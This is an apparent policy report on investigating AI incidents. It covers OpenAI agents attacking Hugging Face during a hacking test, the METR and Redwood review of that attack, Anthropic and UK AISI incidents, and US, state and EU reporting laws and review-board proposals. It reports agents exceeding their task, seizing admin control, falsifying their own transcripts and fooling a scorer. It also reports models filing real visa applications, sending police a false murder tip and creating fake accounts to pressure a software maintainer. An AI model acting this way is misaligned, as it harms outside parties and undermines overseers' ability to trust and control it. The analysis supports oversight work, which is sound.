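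OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned, closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

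The answer to that question was useful to any other company that uses the test, although the question could have been a way to blame the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Some of the NTSB's most useful findings about the Tempe crash, such as Uber's lack of a safety plan, concerned similar subjects.

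METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had the power to redact the published report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30. The version the investigators gave the company privately had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details might have helped outsiders understand where the behaviour came from.

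### Three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more before they left. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how much was missing. They offered to continue with the existing data if their report could explain this limitation, and OpenAI chose that option because a fuller collection would take much longer.

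During a second visit in early August, the investigators checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of the messages agents had sent one another and searched for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then assembled about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited the investigators back for two more days.

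In total, the investigators worked on site for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts. When they repeated the check, they could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. If 5 per cent of messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would have given at least 99 matches only about 4 per cent of the time.

On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra data that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, although all the ones they found were small tests. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have omitted this.

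An investigator with the power to compel disclosure could have demanded the full collection at the start, but would still have needed a way to check that it was complete. The NTSB had no such check when Boeing failed to find its fuel tank study. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice when it didn't have to.

### What the investigators could establish

| Question | What they found | What remained open |
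|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model powered about 95 per cent of the attackers. | Whether the agents also hacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face |
| Why did they attack? | They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. | How the behaviour arose in training |
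| Did they try to hide what they did? | They often tried to fool the scorer, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. | Whether subtler deception escaped notice |
| How dangerous was the behaviour? | They could carry out large projects together. | Whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances |

The published detail helps readers correct mistakes in other accounts. Common Dreams, for example, described the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, but the investigators found little evidence of that. The agents' clearest attempts to deceive people targeted Hugging Face and others they were hacking.

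The investigators could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could describe what the agents had written about their reasons for attacking, but could not test those reasons by changing one condition, such as the instructions, and seeing whether the agents still attacked.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model as well might have reduced this risk.

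The investigators' relationship with OpenAI was a further difficulty. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. They acknowledged that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers cannot tell how much difference this made. The NTSB also relies on companies' help, but it can investigate a plane crash without being invited.

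### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out on 26 August, alongside the outside investigators' 91-page report (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not verify it. But it covers events they were not permitted to assess, including several warnings before the attack.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and repaired it, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

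Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this history as a series of missed chances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response had not known about the message board or its significance. OpenAI's technical report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

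Fischhoff's experiments are a reason not to judge the June decision too harshly, since one alert among many looks much more important once the outcome is known. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse this way because staff had already found a serious compromise. An outside investigator could have asked who approved that decision and what they knew. It fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but the agreed questions did not cover it.

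OpenAI's response also involved outside lawyers, and the experts assisting them included the security firm CrowdStrike. Schwarcz and colleagues found that companies use this arrangement to keep findings away from plaintiffs. Yet OpenAI published a detailed account with some damaging admissions. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so staying silent would have protected OpenAI less than it usually protects a company. Outsiders cannot know whether the lawyers received a franker account.

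The company also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and removed from that research environment the software its agents had exploited. It reported the flaws to the software's maker, JFrog, and helped check the repairs. The repairs benefit other organisations that use the software, even if they never read either report.

OpenAI later ran its production safety system on records from the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Like Volvo when it simulated the Tempe crash, OpenAI was testing its own product on a failure it already understood. The result suggests that the safeguards would help against a similar attack, but it does not show how well they would work against an unfamiliar one.

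### Consent or compulsion

Arnold and Llerena complained that "the only people to examine this incident did so at OpenAI's discretion". They want a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that can compel documents and testimony. The gaps in the Hugging Face investigation support their case, since a body with those powers could have examined the decision to resume testing and the training of the main model.

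In their report, the investigators called early voluntary access very valuable and thought their work set an excellent precedent. They started nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and published four weeks later, while the NTSB usually takes 12 to 24 months. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. The researchers might have been more guarded if a government lawyer had summoned them.

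The two positions are compatible. Arnold and Llerena want their proposed body to work with outside experts such as METR, and a company could still invite investigators before the government's inquiry began. GovAI similarly concluded that voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

Congress has tried to get some of those answers. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management opened an inquiry in September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI 16 questions and accused it of recklessly continuing tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to the Deccan Chronicle. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked about the restrictions on the independent investigators.

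Hawley's complaint does not necessarily contradict the investigators, who said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Those conclusions concerned the agents' behaviour, while the senators also wanted to know how the company had behaved. But opening a letter by calling a company reckless is unlikely to make its staff more candid.

### Other failures and how they came to light

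LawAI noted that Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, joined OpenAI in announcing serious containment failures that summer. The disclosures came about in different ways and drew different amounts of outside scrutiny.

| Failure | Who brought it to light | How long it took | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the last major attack | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research by invitation |
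| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic | At least three weeks for an incident in June | Anthropic, which also agreed to a METR review |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | Anthropic | More than four months until the public heard about those filed in May | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false murder tip | Anthropic | Nearly 12 weeks until the public heard | Anthropic |
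| An Anthropic model attacked a software project during a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute | Public by September, after a test in July | The institute and Anthropic, separately |

When a practice visa application form failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself told the government about them.

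The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

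Neither event did much harm, so a threshold based only on actual damage would probably have missed both. Yet they exposed a weakness that could do more harm on another website, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

These disclosures are evidence against the most pessimistic view of companies' incentives. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the police had dismissed the tip as spam and no outsider had publicly traced either event to an AI model. But it disclosed them in October, after months of public attention to rogue agents, when concealment may have looked riskier than usual and one more disclosure less damaging. The failures were also fairly minor, and Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that firms might disclose minor harms while hiding worse ones. But Anthropic had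 already disclosed the more serious break-ins at three organisations, so that warning does not fit its record very well.

This openness had mixed consequences. Several journalists covered the story, including Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, and the White House responded by demanding that AI developers disclose incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attribute the demand to Anthropic's reports about government systems. Other companies might conclude that disclosure brings more regulation, but they might also notice that the police objected to the delay, which is a reason to report sooner.

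Voluntary answers can also be incomplete. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, as PBS reported, and members of Congress wrote to the company on 10 August to ask whether anyone there or at Irregular, an outside security firm, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. The Office of Rep. Casar repeated the question in a follow-up letter because Anthropic's reply had not addressed it. The omission was conspicuous because OpenAI had published its own early warnings by then, but it does not prove that Anthropic had missed any.

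Anthropic was more critical of its models' behaviour. It found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

### The British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

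In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which describes its replays of the scenario. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. The METR and Redwood investigators could not run this kind of experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

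Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the drop in attacks may therefore come from better recognition of tests and may not carry over to behaviour outside them.

The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test it was reviewing, so it had some reason to emphasise the model's conduct over its own decision to leave internet access on. Anthropic had the opposite incentive. CNN (2026) quoted what appears to be an early statement about this test, in which the company stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions". By October, Anthropic was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

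Two reports by organisations with different interests are more reliable than one, because each organisation could challenge the other for shifting blame unfairly. The NTSB's party system works as well as it does for much the same reason. The maintainer of the software project also had an interest in the findings but did not write either report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR agreed to review Anthropic's cyber incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a longer-lasting arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

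OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Evaluators already inside a company can start work as soon as something goes wrong. They may also notice failures that have no outside victim, which makes concealment less attractive. Because they know the company, they save the time that Wijk and colleagues spent learning what data existed.

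Unlike banks, which cannot send their examiners away, AI companies granted this access voluntarily and could decline to renew it. Wijk and colleagues were already worried about future invitations after six days at OpenAI, and evaluators whose continuing work depends on access have more to lose. A narrow scope can also keep an awkward subject out of a report without any redaction.

### From voluntary reviews to compulsory ones

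The Hugging Face investigation shows that a few skilled outsiders can reconstruct a very complicated AI failure within a month. A body that conducts compulsory reviews could probably do the same with comparable expertise and computing power. Subpoenas alone would not be enough, since the investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had collected the data.

It is much harder to predict how companies would behave if a serious failure automatically led to a public review. OpenAI invited outsiders after its role was public and negotiated what they would examine. Because it could have refused any outside review, it had no need to argue that the damage fell below a severity threshold. A company that could not refuse an investigation or limit its scope might keep better records because it expected to need them, or write less down because it feared what investigators would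 find.

The cases that outsiders can study are a small and unusual sample. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) mentions attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong. Most of these incidents may be trivial, but the companies decide which ones to describe in detail, and outsiders cannot check whether they have chosen the most serious.

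## What triggers a report or a review under AI law

Some laws limit AI companies' choice over which failures to disclose. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the EU has imposed a similar duty since August 2025. None of these laws requires an independent public review.

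### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any *critical safety incident*, which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to "death or bodily injury".
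- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

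One injury is therefore enough if the developer has lost control of a model, but a cyberattack that injures nobody generally has to cause enormous losses. Only the fourth item covers near misses, and only when the model deceives its own developer. In the British government's test, a model set up fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Deceiving him would not count because he did not work for the developer.

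A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by late November. In New York, the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

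California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't limit how long a firm takes to notice a failure. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip, then told them within days or weeks. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between noticing the tip and telling the police.

The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only an annual summary that combines incidents and names no companies. The Joint Commission treats sentinel events similarly. A rival developer might learn that someone had lost control of a model, but not how to avoid the same failure.

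California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state before the developer did. This makes concealment riskier, but only for failures that outsiders notice. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is small for such a company.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in requiring annual independent audits of frontier models. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor may discover that a company keeps poor records of its incidents, but the audit takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong and does not investigate a particular failure.

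### The European duty

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. Both use the term *serious incident*, which the Act defines as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
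- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than California's definition, since it has no minimum number of victims and covers discrimination as well as physical harm. But it still depends on harm that has already happened.

Under Article 55, the developer must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches to 15 for serious harm to health or property.

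Companies must send Article 73 reports to national regulators, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and must then investigate the incident themselves. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance defines indirect harm broadly. Under the guidance, for example, an AI system indirectly causes an injury if it misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose a harmful treatment.

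OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta explain that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Act also may not cover the attack, since it regulates models that companies put on the European market and most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model.

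The AI Office can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a developer. Its inquiry is closer to an NHTSA investigation than to an NTSB one because the same body finds the facts and imposes the penalty. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish a full account of what happened. OpenAI's decision to report despite the legal doubt counts against the view that companies disclose only what they must. But the AI Office's complaint suggests that a company can notify a regulator promptly and still tell it too little.

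### Voluntary federal practices

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a government website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. Its demand may influence companies that want government contracts, but no statute penalizes ignoring it.

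The next day, the National Security Agency, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

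A *control near miss* is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Companies can share reports of both with the three agencies. Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The last step would have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

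The table applies the three definitions to the incidents of 2026. California officials gave their view of the Hugging Face attack, but the other entries are unofficial interpretations of the definitions.

| Incident | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed | Yes |
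| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government statistics portal | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |
| An Anthropic model filed visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false murder tip | No | No | Arguable |
| An Anthropic model attacked a software project in a British test | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |

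Only one definition clearly covers the year's most serious incident, and companies are not required to follow it. A federal agency that relied only on legally required reports would have learned about hardly any of these failures.

The police tip shows a weakness in the federal definition. Anthropic had not forbidden its model to submit forms, so whether the tip was a control incident depends partly on the limits the company had set. A developer that gives its agents few instructions may have fewer control incidents than a careful one, even if its agents do more harm. This matters little while reporting is voluntary, but compulsory reporting would give companies a reason to set fewer limits.

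### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States used to have a board that investigated cybersecurity failures and published its findings. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in February 2022. The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* says the government modelled the board on the NTSB. But the board had no subpoena power, and its members were senior officials and industry experts with other full-time jobs.

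The trigger for the Cyber Safety Review Board was largely discretionary. Biden's order told the homeland security secretary to convene the board after any incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group, but officials also decided when to form one. The order assigned the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, in which Russian spies entered federal networks through a software update. The board never did that review. It started with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and then studied the extortion group Lapsus$.

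Its third report, published in April 2024, was the most critical. Chinese hackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, then learned that it was wrong. Microsoft admitted this to the board in November 2023 but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

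In this case, the review depended on cooperation but still produced a critical report. It corrected a misleading public account, which a confidential report to a regulator would not necessarily have done. A month after the report, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. That may be evidence of learning, although the company had begun a security programme before the board finished and also faced angry government customers. Microsoft could have refused to answer the board's questions, but that would have been awkward because it sells so much software to the government. An AI developer with fewer federal contracts might find it easier to refuse.

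The board's membership created conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft, so she recused herself from the Microsoft review. Recusal protects a review's credibility but removes some of its best experts. Unlike the NTSB, which keeps companies out of the final analysis, the cyber board had people from industry approve the final report.

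In April 2023 DHS sent Congress *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have written the board into law. Congress did not pass it. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a similar law so that no future president could abolish the board. He also wanted "an automatic process" for investigating such events.

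Six months later, in January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that broke into American telephone companies. The board never published a report on it. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* attributes the dismissals to cost-cutting and a change of priorities at DHS, and reports that four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. A review body created by presidential order can be shut down in the middle of an investigation, whereas the NTSB has a firmer legal basis because Congress created it by statute.

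### Bills for a new board

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or liability.

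The proposed board would fix several weaknesses of the old cyber board, but its narrow remit might exclude some of the failures that led to the proposal. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the attack on it would qualify only if the company counts as critical infrastructure. The Australian portal belongs to a foreign government. The board could also examine near misses in which someone "narrowly averted" an unauthorised attack, but a successful attack on a less important target is not obviously a near miss.

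In November, a bipartisan group of lawmakers also proposed a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages and reports that lawmakers are seeking safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. Support from both parties may matter more at this stage than the board's exact powers, since the previous board did not survive a change of president.

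### Bills about reporting

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* has the widest definition of an incident. It would cover any event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. The definition doesn't require harm, so an agent that escaped but did nothing further could qualify. NIST would publish guidance on what counts as a material increase.

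But reporting would be voluntary. Companies, researchers and members of civil society groups could send information to NIST, which would review it, identify the causes and publish suitable cases in a database. The law would exempt the original submissions from public records requests, and a company would not lose legal privilege by sharing them. Schwarcz and colleagues proposed giving companies similar protection after cyberattacks, but the companies would have to disclose more in return.

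Under the bill, NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident, but the developer would have no veto. NIST could also use public reports, so a company could not keep a well-known failure out of the database by staying silent. The bill would require NIST to anonymise "those affected" unless they consent. If that phrase covers the developer, readers could learn about a failure but could not check whether the company responsible later fixed it.

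Warner's bill would make one part of his system compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. The bill is much stricter about testing before release than about disclosure after a failure.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the federal government, with civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations. According to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that used at least $100 million of computing. The Department of Homeland Security could order these companies to slow or shut down a model if, for example, the model tried to evade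 a shutdown order, or an incident killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of economic damage.

Those last two figures are thresholds for government intervention, not for reporting. Still, they could discourage candour, because a company that reports an incident might give DHS a reason to shut down its most profitable product, a far worse consequence than an ordinary review. Cruise's experience suggests that losing permission to operate can hurt a company much more than a fine does. On the other hand, a penalty of $20 million a day would make concealment expensive if anyone discovered it.

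The bill's Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, has a separate AI Incident Reporting Act. His office says developers would file an initial report and add details as they learned more. That would make it safer for a company to report before it knows the cause. By contrast, a House Science Committee draft (2026) asks NIST only to "seek to convene stakeholders to consider the development" of a voluntary process.

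It is hard to say which of these could pass. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, despite the White House's steady opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

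### Narrow or wide thresholds

The main argument for a wide threshold is that serious accidents often have harmless precursors, like the near miss before the crash of TWA Flight 514. Under California's threshold, the state might not receive its first report of a loss of control until someone had been hurt. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and says that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If no incidents meet the reporting threshold, the state cannot gather much evidence from the reporting requirement.

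A wide threshold might also make companies less afraid to report. A report is a scandal when a company files one only after killing someone or coming close to catastrophe, but journalists would learn very little from one more report if every large developer filed dozens a year.

The usual objection to broad reporting and review is that there would be too many incidents to handle. According to R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity*, Paul Rosenzweig argued in 2018 that a computer safety board would need a threshold for review because there are so many cyberattacks. AI developers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in 2026. But reading a report takes far less work than investigating a failure. At the 15 minutes that NHTSA allows for its simplest crash reports, 20,000 AI reports would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for about three full-time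 staff. Fully investigating even 1 per cent of them would mean 200 investigations, each perhaps as demanding as the one at OpenAI. The workload is therefore a good reason to limit reviews but a weaker reason to limit reports.

Reporting would burden companies too. Someone has to decide whether each odd log entry qualifies, and engineers filling out forms have less time for repairs. A vague word such as "significant" makes this worse, because a cautious company may report everything while a less scrupulous one reports nothing.

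There is more reason for secrecy about AI incidents than about most crashes. A report on how an agent escaped may describe an unrepaired software flaw that attackers could use, and it may reveal how a developer trains its models. These are good reasons to delay publication or remove some details, but not to keep the incident from the government. The government would have to protect the reports, since a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for spies.

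Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. The criminal risk may be limited for now. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Private lawsuits are a separate risk, and the interviews with cybersecurity lawyers suggest that companies may act on their fear of being sued even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

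Finally, companies want a single national rule. A developer could soon have to report the same failure within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California and two to 15 days in Europe. The three states' definitions are so similar that one report, with small changes, might serve them all, and SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal standard instead of its own. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would go further and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. Gizmodo reports that it would also require large developers to plan for severe harms and let auditors check that they follow their plans. If Congress overrode the states' incident rules and replaced them with a voluntary system, a developer might have no specific legal duty to tell any American authority about a loss of control, even a fatal one.

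## How a threshold-triggered review for AI could be designed

Even the strictest of these laws ends with a report to a government office. Several researchers have proposed that a serious AI failure should also lead to an outside investigation. They disagree about which failures should qualify, who should investigate and whether anyone should be able to order a repair.

### The published proposals

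The policy brief that GovAI published in September 2026 comes closest to a complete system. It makes seven recommendations:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent to those responsible for it
- specify what data developers must preserve
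- encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

Dixon and Frase want an independent investigation agency and three channels for reporting AI incidents in every sector. Companies would have to report some incidents through the first channel and could volunteer others through the second. The third would be for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would use the same standard questions so that analysts could compare the answers.

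Utah lets some AI companies test products under exemptions from its rules. *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes an Aspen Policy Academy proposal to have these companies pledge to publish investigators' findings, instead of legally requiring them to. The state can ask for the pledge in return for the exemption, but a developer that needs no exemption could ignore it. The proposal also covers only direct harm, so it would exclude near misses.

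*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving the government much more power. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency would investigate and could make all relevant developers change their safeguards. Combining the jobs that the NTSB and the FAA do separately in aviation might speed up repairs, but engineers would be confiding in an agency that could give their employer orders. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, which would exclude the unreleased model that ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

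### What counts as severe

Actual harm is the easiest threshold to apply. A death or a break-in leaves evidence that outsiders can check, and accident boards have used such thresholds for decades. But a dangerous failure that happened to hurt nobody would not trigger a review.

Ortega's test covers possible harm, and it is more precise than most because it uses the developer's own claims. For example, if a company has written that its model cannot help an amateur find serious software flaws, and an amateur then uses the model to find one, the company must report it. A company could avoid having to report by making vaguer claims, unless someone checks the claims before release.

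A list of forbidden actions leaves less to judgement, because whether an agent used a password that nobody had given it, for example, is a question of fact. However, the law would need to set a minimum list for all companies, so that a company could not avoid breaches by setting fewer limits.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) emphasises novelty, proposing that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. Regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. This focuses attention on the failures people can learn most from, but companies would have to guess what would surprise an outsider. Hindsight bias makes that harder, because a failure may seem obvious to engineers once they have found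 its cause.

These tests could serve different purposes. Breaching a limit could require a brief notice, and serious harm could automatically trigger a review. The review body could then choose further cases based on their possible harm and novelty. Nobody has tried this combination on AI.

### Severity as a filter

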